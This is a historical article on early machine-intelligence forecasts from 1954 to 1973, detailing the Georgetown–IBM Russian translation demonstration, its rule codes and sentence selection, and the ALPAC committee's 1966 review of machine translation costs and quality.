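# Early forecasts of machine intelligence, 1954 to 1973, and the first AI winter

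## Background: computers, researchers and funders in the 1950s

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. The field got its name in 1955. Over the next two decades, several of its founders predicted when their machines would reach particular goals, as did researchers in machine translation, the translation of text from one human language to another by computer. They expected computers to translate Russian, beat the world chess champion, prove new theorems and, before long, become "human-level machines", able to match an ordinary adult across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Nearly all the dates passed with the goal unmet. Official reviews in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 were harsh, and later writers called the years that followed the first "AI winter", a period of sharply reduced funding and confidence.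 The phrase dates only from 1984, and historians disagree about whether it fits the 1970s.

### A computer in 1954

The IBM 701 was fairly typical of the machines the forecasters knew. IBM designed it during the Korean War under the name "Defense Calculator", and said it could do more than 16,000 additions or 2,000 multiplications a second. Its working memory consisted of 72 cathode-ray tubes, similar to television tubes, which together held 2,048 "words" of 36 binary digits (bits) each, according to History of Information's *IBM Announces the 706 Electrostatic Storage Unit*. That comes to 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes. At six bits a letter, about 2,000 words of English would have filled it, leaving no room for the program. Magnetic drums and tapes held far more but were much slower to read. According to Columbia University's *The IBM 701 Defense Calculator*, the machine rented for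 about $16,000 a month and IBM built 19 of them, mostly for users such as national laboratories, aircraft manufacturers and the Weather Bureau.

These customers wanted arithmetic. An engineer studying the flow of air over a wing already had the equations and needed only the numbers worked out, and the 701's built-in instructions suited that job. Letters are easy to code as numbers (A is 1, B is 2), but nobody had an equation for translating a Russian sentence into English or finding the proof of a theorem. A programmer had to invent a procedure and fit it into nine kilobytes, as a team from Georgetown University and IBM did for a small set of Russian sentences in January 1954.

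### Symbols, neurons and search

Researchers had two broad ideas about what such a procedure should look like. In the symbolic approach, a program stores statements as strings of symbols and changes them according to explicit rules. Suppose its memory contains "IF rain THEN wet" and "rain", and one of its rules is to write q whenever the memory contains both "IF p THEN q" and p. The program matches the symbols and writes "wet". It uses no knowledge of weather, so it would do the same with nonsense words.

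The rival approach used networks of simulated neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. For example, a neuron with two inputs, a weight of 0.6 on each, and a threshold of 1 fires only when both inputs are on. If the weights are raised to 1.2, it fires when either is on. A training procedure makes many small adjustments to the weights until the network gives the right answers, without a programmer writing the rule. Most of the forecasts made between 1954 and 1973 were based on symbolic programs, but the language models that met some of the same goals half a century later are trained networks.

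Whatever its rules, a symbolic program soon has to choose among them, and here it meets the difficulty that runs through the whole history. Imagine a program looking for a route across a city, with three streets to choose from at every crossing. Its possible routes form a search tree, the branching set of positions or steps that it could reach from its starting point. The branching factor is the average number of choices at each point, in this case three. With a branching factor of *b* and a route *d* crossings long, there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> routes to examine:

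- for 10 crossings, 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 routes;
- for 20 crossings, 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion;
- for 30 crossings, 3<sup>30</sup>, or about 206 trillion.

If a 701 could check a whole route in the time of a single addition, which greatly overstates its speed, the first search would take under four seconds, the second two and a half days, and the third about 400 years. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A machine a thousand times as fast could search only six or seven crossings further in the same time.

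The alternative is to leave most of the tree unexamined by using a heuristic, a rule of thumb such as "ignore any street that leads away from the destination". If that leaves two streets at each crossing instead of three, the 30-crossing search drops from 400 years to about 19 hours. But the rule may also exclude the answer. If the only bridge over the river lies behind the starting point, the program will never find the route.

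### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

The best-known early forecast of machine intelligence predates the term "artificial intelligence". The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to say which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The machine therefore had to fool the interrogator at least three times in ten, fewer than the five in ten expected if the interrogator could only guess.

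Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage that ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits. He inclined to the low end and supposed that most of it held visual memories. From this he arrived at 10<sup>9</sup> bits for the machine, more than 13,000 times the working memory of a 701. He saw no need for faster machines, because electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He thought the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that some sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years if they discarded nothing. (At that rate, working every day, they would produce 1.1 billion digits.) He thought a quicker method desirable, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. He also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments,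 and called his beliefs conjectures.

No such machine existed by 2000, and the forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games under nearly the conditions Turing had described, with five-minute limits and a human and a machine side by side. GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, passed for the human in 73 per cent of its games when told to play a shy, slangy young person, so the interrogators were right only 27 per cent of the time. Without the persona it passed in 36 per cent, which met Turing's threshold but not the stricter standard of indistinguishability that Jones and Bergen applied.

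One of the comparison programs was ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot of the 1960s, which interrogators identified correctly 77 per cent of the time. A program from Turing's own era of computing was thus only seven points short of his threshold, which suggests that the threshold was easier to reach than its reputation implies. His forecast of the storage needed, however, looks much too low. Llama 3.1, a Meta model that also did well with the persona, has 405 billion weights, which at 16 bits each take up some 6,500 times the storage he allowed. No program of the size he had in mind has won the game, though nobody has shown that winning requires as much storage as Llama 3.1 uses.

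Turing was far more cautious about a harder version of his test. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, takes this as proof that he never expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. That goes a little far, since his 1950 paper gives a date for a limited success. The two statements are compatible if read as forecasts about an easy test and a hard one.

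### The Dartmouth proposal

Five years after Turing's paper, four Americans asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a study of machine intelligence. The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), dated 31 August. The signatories were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College; Marvin Minsky, then at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped to design the IBM 701; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. They asked for $13,500 to bring ten men together for two months in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Their seven topics included language, abstraction, self-improvement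 and "neuron nets". Like Turing, they considered limited machine capacity a lesser obstacle than their own inability to write programs that made full use of it.

The scientists expected "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems if a carefully selected group worked on them together for a summer. They gave no date for a human-level machine. In his part of the application, Rochester described two routes to a machine capable of originality. He thought either would probably succeed eventually, but he could not tell "how many years or generations it would take". A common retelling, as in a University of Sydney article (2024), has the scientists convinced that they could solve machine intelligence in a single summer, which is much more than they promised.

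Even the modest version was optimistic, but Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh judge the four fairly leniently in *AI prediction case study 1*. Computers were already doing mathematical work that only highly skilled people had been able to do, so there was little reason in 1955 to suspect that reading plain English would be harder. Logic and information theory had also advanced quickly. But Armstrong and his colleagues also note that philosophers had long pointed out how subtle the mind is, and that anyone hoping to reproduce intelligence on a machine like the 701 was assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

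The summer went badly as a joint project. The foundation gave $7,500, less than requested. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, written fifty years later, McCarthy partly blamed the smaller grant but mainly blamed the participants, who came at different times with their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". He had written in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that there was no real joint work. Only two groups had results from running programs, and both had begun their work before the summer. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw had one that proved theorems in logic. The summer did lead to some useful work. Minsky suggested a heuristic for proving geometry theorems by computer, which was to attempt only statements that hold true in a drawn diagram, and IBM had a working geometry prover by 1959. McCarthy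 developed an idea from Newell and Simon's team into Lisp, a programming language for symbols. But the summer did not produce the breakthrough towards human-level AI that he had privately hoped for.

### The founders and their funders

McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, who were all at Dartmouth, dominated the field for the next twenty years. Newell was a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit body that served the US Air Force, and Simon was a social scientist who had come to computers from studying how organisations make decisions. Newell and Simon built up AI at what became Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Minsky did the same at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as did McCarthy at Stanford after a period at MIT. All four preferred the symbolic approach, as the historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications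 of the ACM. Minsky had changed his mind, since as a student he had built a learning machine out of artificial neurons.

Most of the money came from the military, as did about 80 per cent of all federal research funds in the 1950s. Newell and Simon worked on RAND's computer, the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research supported Minsky, and the Navy paid for the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's network of simulated neurons. In the 1960s the Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) became the main source. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. ARPA chose groups it knew, held no formal competition and asked for no specific results. In Britain the corresponding body was the Science Research Council, a civilian agency, and the most important laboratory was Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

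Haigh argues that this arrangement encouraged large promises. AI had no products to sell and needed expensive computers, so it depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close. The argument is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Turing made his forecast without a grant to win, and a sponsor that asked for no specific results was not demanding forecasts with dates. Still, a field with so few sponsors was vulnerable if one of them lost patience.

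### Forecasts and reports, 1954 to 1973

- **1954:** Georgetown University and IBM demonstrate machine translation from Russian, and predictions of practical use within a few years follow.
- **1958:** Simon and Newell give computers ten years to become world chess champion and to prove an important new theorem.
- **1960:** Simon expects machines to be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years", a passage that Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM.
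- **1965:** Simon gives machines twenty years to become capable of "any work a man can do". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacks the field in a paper for RAND.
- **1966:** A US government advisory committee, ALPAC, publishes its report on machine translation, and American funding for the work dries up.
- **1967:** Minsky expects the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation".
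- **1973:** The Science Research Council publishes a critical survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill.

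## The Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched the sentence "Mi pyeryedayem mislyi posryedstvom ryechyi" onto a card for an IBM 701. A few seconds later the printer produced "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day, and newspapers across the United States and Europe followed. John Hutchins, who reconstructed the event in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* (2006), thinks this was probably the widest publicity machine translation had ever received. The demonstration's organizers also predicted that machines would be doing practical translation in three to five years.

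Leon Dostert, the head of Georgetown University's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, had the idea for the demonstration. He had been General Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in June 1952, as a sceptic, and left thinking that a small working experiment would be worth more than further theory. He took the plan to his old friend Thomas Watson of IBM, who agreed to collaborate. Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, devised the rules, and the IBM mathematician Peter Sheridan programmed them under Cuthbert Hurd, the director of IBM's Applied Science Division. Garvin described the aim in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* (1967) as a "maximally simple but realistic" set of translation rules that a computer could carry out.

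### From punched card to printed English

The program's dictionary had 250 entries. Some were whole Russian words, and others were stems or endings, so the program could treat one word as two parts. Each entry had one or two English translations and up to three numeric codes. The first code determined which rule the program applied to that entry. The second and third were cues for the rules attached to neighbouring entries.

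Sheridan (1955), in *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701*, described what happened to a sentence:

1. The operator punched the Russian in Latin letters, and the machine converted each letter into a seven-bit number.
2. The program looked up each word in the dictionary, which was on a magnetic drum. If it did not find the whole word, it took the longest stem that matched and looked up the remaining letters as an ending.
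3. It copied the English translations and the codes into the fast memory.
4. After doing this for the whole sentence, it worked through the entries, applied the rules and printed the English.

The program came to about 2,400 instructions, according to Macdonald (1954), in *Language Translation by Machine*, a magazine report that also printed the six rules in full. In simpler words, they were:

| First code | What the program checked | What it then did |
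|---|---|---|
| 110 | Does the preceding word carry 21? | If so, swapped the two words |
| 121 | Does the next item carry 221 or 222? | Chose the first translation for 221, the second for 222 |
| 131 | Does the preceding word carry 23? | If so, chose the second translation (often a blank) and kept the order; if not, chose the first and reversed the order |
| 141 | Does the preceding word carry 241 or 242? | Chose the first translation for 241, the second for 242 |
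| 151 | Does the following word carry 25? | If so, chose the second translation; if not, the first |
| none | Nothing | Copied the first translation |

IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the demonstration, gives the simplest example. The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, with the word order reversed. In the program's dictionary, *gyeneral* carried the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. Code 110 made the program check the previous word, where it found 21 and so printed "major" before "general". The same two codes handled a larger difference between the languages. One of the Russian chemistry sentences begins, word for word, "gasoline they-obtain". "Gasoline" carried 21 and "they obtain" carried 110, so the output was "They obtain gasoline out of crude oil."

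### A sentence about an angle

Several reports reprinted a longer example, "Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu". The program divided this sentence into thirteen items. A dash means there was no code or no second translation.

| Russian item | First translation | Second translation | Three codes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | – | –, –, – | magnitude |
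| ugl- | coal | angle | 121, –, 25 | angle |
| -a | of | – | 131, 222, 25 | "of", moved before "angle" |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | – | –, –, – | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation | the relation | 151, –, – | the relation |
| -yem | by | – | 131, –, – | "by", moved before "the relation" |
| dlyin- | length | – | –, –, – | length |
| -i | of | – | 131, –, 25 | "of", moved before "length" |
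| dug- | arc | – | –, –, – | arc |
| -i | of | – | 131, –, 25 | "of", moved before "arc" |
| k | to | for | 121, –, 23 | to |
| radyius- | radius | – | –, 221, – | radius |
| -u | to | – | 131, –, – | nothing |

The first word had only one translation, so the program copied it. The stem *ugl-* had two, and its code, 121, made the program check the next item, the ending *-a*. The ending carried the code 222, which selected the second translation, "angle". To translate the ending itself, the program followed the ending's first code, 131, and looked back for a 23. It found none, so it chose "of" and put it before "angle". It produced "by the relation", "of length" and "of arc" in the same way. Near the end, the code 221 on *radyius-* selected "to" as the translation of *k*. The ending *-u* would normally have added a second "to", but *k* carried the code 23, so the program left the ending blank.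 The program printed "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

In another sentence, on the quality of coal, the word was *uglya*. The ending *-ya* carried 221 instead of 222, so the same rule gave "coal". The Russian words for angle (*ugol*) and coal (*ugol'*) have different genitive forms, *ugla* and *uglya*, so a list of whole word forms would have left no ambiguity. The program created the ambiguity by cutting both words back to *ugl-*, then resolved it by checking the letters it had cut off. *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954), a front-page report for the New York Herald Tribune, attributed the result to Garvin's rules of "syntax and context", although this check used letters from the word itself.

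The rest of the sentence did not affect the choice. If the operator had punched *ugla* by mistake in the sentence about coal, the codes would have produced "The quality of angle is determined by calory content", and the program would not have flagged the error. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel later centred his case against fully automatic translation on a harder kind of ambiguity, in which the spelling is identical and only knowledge of the subject settles the meaning.

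### How Georgetown chose the sentences

Dostert and Garvin limited the dictionary to the words that the sentences needed. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and repeated a few patterns, as in "TNT is prepared out of coal", "Ammonite is prepared out of saltpeter" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". Chemistry was partly a sensible choice, since technical words tend to have one specialised meaning. The other sentences dealt with politics, law, military affairs and other general matters, and journalists quoted these more often.

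Before handing the rules to Sheridan, the linguists tried them on government officials and others in Washington who knew no Russian. Each volunteer received a sentence and a set of cards, looked up the words and followed the instructions. According to Macdonald, the volunteers produced a correct English sentence after about five minutes. This was a good test of whether the instructions were complete enough for a machine, but it couldn't show how well the rules would work on sentences that Garvin had not prepared. Sheridan likewise based his programming assumptions on ten sentences chosen to represent the different constructions, then confirmed them on a larger sample.

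Sources disagree on how many sentences the machine translated. IBM said "more than sixty". Garvin's 1967 list has 49, and the newspapers and magazines of the time printed only twelve between them. Hutchins combined these with eleven more that the ALPAC committee quoted in 1966 and arrived at 61, not counting small variations in wording. That supports IBM's figure, although he also wonders whether the organisers cut the public showing short. Sheridan put the total at two hundred. The Globe and Mail's *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (February 1954) also describes the machine as "eventually" translating 200 sentences. That total may have included private runs, but Sheridan wrote as if all two hundred belonged to the January demonstration.

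The computer did look up the words, apply the rules and assemble the English, so the demonstration was not a fraud. But Hutchins distinguishes between the two groups of sentences. The chemistry patterns could take new nouns, which gave the program some generality there. The general sentences, which most impressed the press, depended on entries and codes made for the demonstration.

### The forecasts and who made them

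Dostert made the best-known forecast, in the press release. "Five, perhaps three years hence", he said, electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact." The phrase "functional areas" is vague, but he probably meant fields such as chemistry and engineering. If so, he expected usable technical translation from several languages between January 1957 and January 1959. According to Ubell, he also expected that in three to five years machines would be able to read printed text, so nobody would have to punch cards.

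There are three versions of Dostert's estimate of how many rules translation would need. In IBM's press release, he thought that scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as one hundred "rule-tags", with the original six remaining basic. Ubell reported that 100 rules for 20,000 words would be enough for "free translation". In Macdonald's version, about a hundred rules might be enough for any Russian sentence. These are very different tasks, and the one in IBM's release is the least ambitious. The release does not mention 20,000 words, so Hutchins supposes that Dostert gave that figure in reply to journalists' questions.

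Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported in the New York Times that IBM would design a computer for translation. Hurd expected it to be ready within three to five years, and the Georgetown scholars believed they could complete the linguistic side by then. Sheridan gave the same estimate a month later, provided that scientists started at once. He told the United Press, the Globe and Mail's source, that 60,000 dictionary entries and 60 to 100 rules would be enough to translate a whole area of technical literature freely. He also thought that the 701 could "learn" only about 500 words, so the dictionary he wanted was about 120 times its capacity.

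Journalists added forecasts of their own. Ubell made the boldest, writing that the machine would eventually translate a sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework, using the correct meaning of "apron". He cited no source, and Hutchins, who found the claim in no other newspaper, thinks it was probably Ubell's own idea. Plumb saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words or languages. The Globe and Mail's report opened with a machine that could translate a whole Russian book "at a glance", which goes well beyond the words it quoted from Sheridan.

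IBM's press release, as well as the press coverage, could have led readers to expect too much, although it contained real cautions. Dostert warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other, and called the experiment "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers made their first flights. He expected to start with a separate dictionary for each technical field and to reach everyday language only later. IBM said that the computer could not think for itself, and that even this small piece of two languages had taken two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. Some reporters repeated these warnings. Gabbett (1954), in the Washington Times Herald, printed the remark about the Russian book in the same sentence as the forecast. But IBM also described the demonstration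 as "an unqualified success" and the linguists' way of handling words with several meanings as "foolproof".

Government officials were in the audience, and Hutchins thinks Dostert probably cared more about attracting money for further research than about the experiment itself. The demonstration did attract funding. This fits Haigh's argument that dependence on a few rich sponsors encouraged large promises, though it doesn't show that Dostert disbelieved what he said.

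### Where the method breaks

The program could accept new words that fit its existing chemistry patterns. Someone could have added an entry for zinc, copied the codes from copper, and obtained "Zinc is obtained out of ore". Words whose meaning depends on their neighbours were harder to add.

The verb *yavlyayetsya*, for example, can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them by the code on the preceding word. "Vladimir" had code 241, which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". "Law" had code 242, which produced "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation". But in the dictionary that Garvin later published, the word for "fighter" also has code 242, which correctly selected "prepares self" rather than "is prepared" for a different verb. With these codes, replacing "Vladimir" with "fighter" in the first sentence produces "Fighter constitutes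 for work late in the morning".

A programmer could repair that sentence by reversing the two translations of one verb and recoding the nouns that go with it. But each noun had room for only one code of this kind, so every ambiguous verb that used the rule would have to divide the nouns into the same two groups. There is no reason to expect verbs to do that.

The program also did not identify which noun belonged to which verb. It did not mark words as nouns, verbs or adjectives, and it searched only the words closest by. In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the subject is "science", but the program chose "constitutes" because of a code on "compounds", the word next to the verb. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". With a different noun in that position, the program could have chosen the wrong verb even though the subject was unchanged.

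Case endings posed a similar problem. Russian often uses an ending where English uses a preposition, and one ending may correspond to several prepositions. Garvin allowed each ending only two translations, a blank or the preposition that seemed to him the most frequent. The ending *-om* could therefore become "by" or nothing, although it sometimes calls for "with" or "as". The sample contained no negatives, no questions and no sentences with more than one clause. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", and the program supplied them only where Garvin had written them into the entries for particular words.

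This makes Dostert's figure of 100 rules for 20,000 words look much less reasonable than it may have sounded. He was allowing about seventeen times as many rules for about eighty times the vocabulary. That might have been plausible if the six rules had covered most of the grammar, leaving only rarer constructions to add, but they were little more than instructions to check a neighbouring word and then choose a translation or swap the word order. Most of the program's information about Russian was in the codes on individual dictionary entries, which Garvin had set to suit a few dozen sentences, so the number of rules left out most of the work.

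Better designs were possible on computers of the period. By 1956 a group in Moscow had a small English-to-Russian program with 952 English words. It recorded whether each word was a noun, verb or adjective and kept the grammar separate from the dictionary. Hutchins considers the program much easier to extend to new subjects, although it too chose translations by checking neighbouring words.

By 1957, when Dostert gave the talk *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research*, the earlier of his two forecast dates had passed and he was more modest. He admitted that he and his colleagues had made up some of the 1954 operations ad hoc and had strictly limited the program's searches and choices. Georgetown now had more than twenty researchers working on Russian organic chemistry. Their analysis of noun and verb endings alone had produced some 500 programming statements, which are not the same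 unit as his hundred rules but covered only one part of the grammar. Rules for deciding when English needs "the" were about 80 per cent accurate on the texts the team had tried. One group was still extending the 1954 technique and had narrowed its work to noun phrases to prepare for a second experiment. Machines for reading print had achieved "partial results", and the only dedicated translation computer in Dostert's survey was a limited design that International Telemeter, a Los Angeles company, was still planning.

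## Machine translation after 1954 and the ALPAC report

By 1957 several American agencies were paying for research on machine translation, and their budgets were growing quickly. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave MIT $18,700 in October 1954, nine months after the Georgetown–IBM demonstration, and $225,000 in 1962. The Air Force spent $400,000 in 1956 and $1.5 million in 1959. These sums come from ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which the sponsors eventually asked to review the field. The committee's totals were:

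| Sponsor | Period | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 1956–1965 | $9,613,000 |
| National Science Foundation | 1954–1965 | $6,585,227 |
| Army | 1958–1965 | $1,322,000 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 1958–1963 | $1,314,869 |
| Navy | 1953–1965 | $971,600 |
| **Total** | | **$19,806,696** |

Ten American universities received NSF grants. The CIA was Georgetown's main sponsor and gave it about $1.6 million, including money that passed through the NSF.

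Nobody knew which method would work, so the agencies funded many at once, as Hutchins explains in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*. Researchers at Georgetown and IBM wanted systems that people could use soon, even if the output was rough. Most other researchers wanted fully automatic translation as good as a human translator's, and regarded human editing as a temporary measure. Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that this aim was impossible in principle, but most projects kept pursuing it.

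The practical groups produced working systems. Georgetown installed its system at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European atomic research centre in Ispra, Italy. In February 1964 the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio put an IBM system into full operation, and that summer it translated about 103,000 Russian words each working day. But human editors had to correct the output, and the average document took 109 days from start to finish.

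### The committee and its question

In October 1963 the director of the NSF, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee to advise the NSF, the CIA and the Department of Defense. The committee, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett (who resigned that December), the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and two former machine translation researchers, David Hays of RAND and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins 1996), Hays and Oettinger had left the field because its progress disappointed them. The committee also heard from people still working in the field, including Garvin, who had devised the rules for the 1954 demonstration.

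The members thought that a government agency could justify paying for this research either as good science with some relevance to its mission or as a way to make translation cheaper or better soon. They concluded that the sponsors' motive had mostly been practical, so they spent the first half of the report on human translators, to find out whether the government had a problem that a machine could solve.

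### The supply and cost of translators

The committee found no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a federal office that sent work to freelance translators, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Government translators earned about $6,850 a year, against a median of $9,000 for government scientists. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums on mechanising a "small and already economically depressed industry". It also thought that the government translated too much, and that a scientist who relied heavily on Russian papers could learn to read them in 200 hours or less.

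Under another programme, however, agencies asked for five times as much translation as the programme could supply. The government paid for this work in Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia with foreign currency that it could not spend elsewhere. The committee dismissed this evidence of unmet demand on the grounds that "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable".

On cost, the Air Force's edited machine translation came to about $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Its own translators cost $40, outside contractors $33, and JPRS only $21.60. Unedited machine output was much cheaper, at $7.63, but slower to read. The committee therefore worked out the saving, *S*, from using it:

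*S* = *C*<sub>H</sub> − *C*<sub>M</sub> − *WN*(*T*<sub>M</sub> − *T*<sub>H</sub>)

*C*<sub>H</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> are the costs of human and machine translation per 1,000 words, *W* is the hourly cost of a reader's time, *N* is the number of readers, and *T*<sub>M</sub> and *T*<sub>H</sub> are the hours each reader needs to read 1,000 words of machine and human translation. With JPRS as the alternative, readers at $10 an hour, and reading times of 0.16 and 0.08 hours, the saving per 1,000 words is $13.97 minus 80 cents for each reader. Machine output is therefore cheaper only for 17 or fewer readers. One agency sent out about 90 per cent of its translations in 175 copies each, which by this formula meant a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words.

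The formula is sensible, but two of its numbers are doubtful. The committee assumed that every copy had a reader who read it in full, although it complained elsewhere about translations that nobody read. It also assumed that machine output took twice as long to read, which was Carroll's result. A study by the American Institutes for Research, which the committee also cited, found readers only 21 per cent slower. That figure would raise the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers, depending on whether it refers to speed or time. However, comprehension in that study was also lower with raw machine output than with human translation, by 29 per cent in physics and 25 per cent in the earth sciences, and the formula did not account for misunderstanding.

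### Carroll's rating experiment

The government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, so Carroll designed one. He took 36 sentences at random from each of four passages in a Russian book, *Machine and Thought*, and collected six English translations of each sentence, three by people and three by machines. The raters were eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Each rated one translation of each of the 144 sentences, without knowing where it came from.

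The raters first scored intelligibility from 1 ("hopelessly unintelligible") to 9 (as clear as ordinary text). They timed themselves with stopwatches. Carroll measured accuracy indirectly. After reading the translation, the rater looked at the original sentence, or for the undergraduates a careful English version of it, and judged how much it added. A score of 1 meant that the original added nothing and a 9 meant that it completely changed or reversed the meaning, so a high score meant a bad translation.

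The undergraduates gave the three human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the three machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On Carroll's scale, 5 meant that "the general idea is intelligible only after considerable study". The translations ranked in almost the same order on accuracy and reading time. A few machine sentences scored better than a few human ones, but every machine translation was clearly worse on average than every human one. A quickly dictated translation scored second best, not significantly below the careful published one. This further weakened the case for machines, because fast human translation was already available.

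All the sentences came from a single book, so the experiment could not show how the systems compared on other subjects, such as organic chemistry. Still, the gap was wide, and the samples ALPAC printed from an article on space biology make it easy to believe. Georgetown's system at Ispra translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The Air Force's system produced "cages of different fabrics" instead of cells of different tissues, because Russian uses one word for cell and cage and another for tissue and fabric. Garvin's codes had handled a few such choices in 1954 because he knew the sentences in advance.

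### ALPAC's verdict and what it wanted to fund

The committee defined machine translation as going from a machine-readable text to a useful translation without any human translating or editing. It concluded that, by that definition, there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and would be none soon. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to edit them, and the result was slightly slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. Garvin, by then at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, told the committee that he would not advise his company to offer a machine translation service, even with human editing.

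A small test of editing gave a more mixed result. Twenty-three translators translated one passage of *Machine and Thought* and corrected a machine translation of another, averaging 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. Eight found editing harder than translating, and eight found it easier. The four fastest translators were 34 per cent slower at editing than at translating, while the four slowest were 37 per cent faster. So the machine was already of some use to slow translators, though the report's main text did not mention this difference. It noted that editing took as long as translating, but that people were willing to do it for less per word.

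ALPAC gave no date for success and did not call it impossible. It thought a sudden breakthrough "very unlikely" and quoted Victor Yngve, the head of MIT's project, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be practical. Yngve believed a machine would first have to "understand" what it was translating, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would know enough to make this possible. The committee wanted the research to continue as science, without promising practical translation.

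The ALPAC report recommended spending on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, including work on grammar, meaning and statistics. It also recommended spending on practical improvements to human translation, such as better ways to measure quality, fewer delays and better reference works. The committee was particularly impressed by a West German military agency in Mannheim, where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a test with four translators, those who worked without the glossary took 66 per cent longer on average.

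Pierce later added a letter proposing $2.5 to $3 million a year for the first area, to be shared among four or five centres. The government had been spending roughly $2 million a year on machine translation and related work, so on paper the committee was proposing to redirect the money and increase it. But the academy had asked for the letter because it feared that the report on its own would end support for computational linguistics too.

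### Objections to the report

Hutchins objects mainly that ALPAC studied only American government agencies' need for translations from Russian into English, and ignored business, industry and all other languages. The sponsors had asked about foreign languages in general, so the committee could have looked beyond Russian. In its defence, most American work on machine translation had been on Russian. If machine translation was not worthwhile for Russian, the committee had little reason to expect better results for languages that researchers had worked on less.

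He also criticises ALPAC's use of the 1954 demonstration. After the samples on space biology, the committee printed eleven sentences from the demonstration and observed that the 1954 sentences were more readable. But Garvin had prepared the 1954 program for its sentences, while the later systems had to translate a new article, and nobody could add missing words to their dictionaries. The committee also did not mention that two of the four later systems were still experimental.

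The comparison is worthless as a measure of ten years' progress, but it was not quite a trick. The committee described the 1954 sentences as "simple, or selected" and was arguing that such results had been "deceptively encouraging", which they had. Larger dictionaries would not have solved the problem either, at least at the Air Force. The consultants Arthur D. Little counted 7,573 corrections to the output of the Air Force's system, and under 5 per cent of them were for words left in Russian. Missing English words made up 35 per cent, more than half of them "a", "an" or "the", while wrong words made up 26 per cent and word order 13 per cent.

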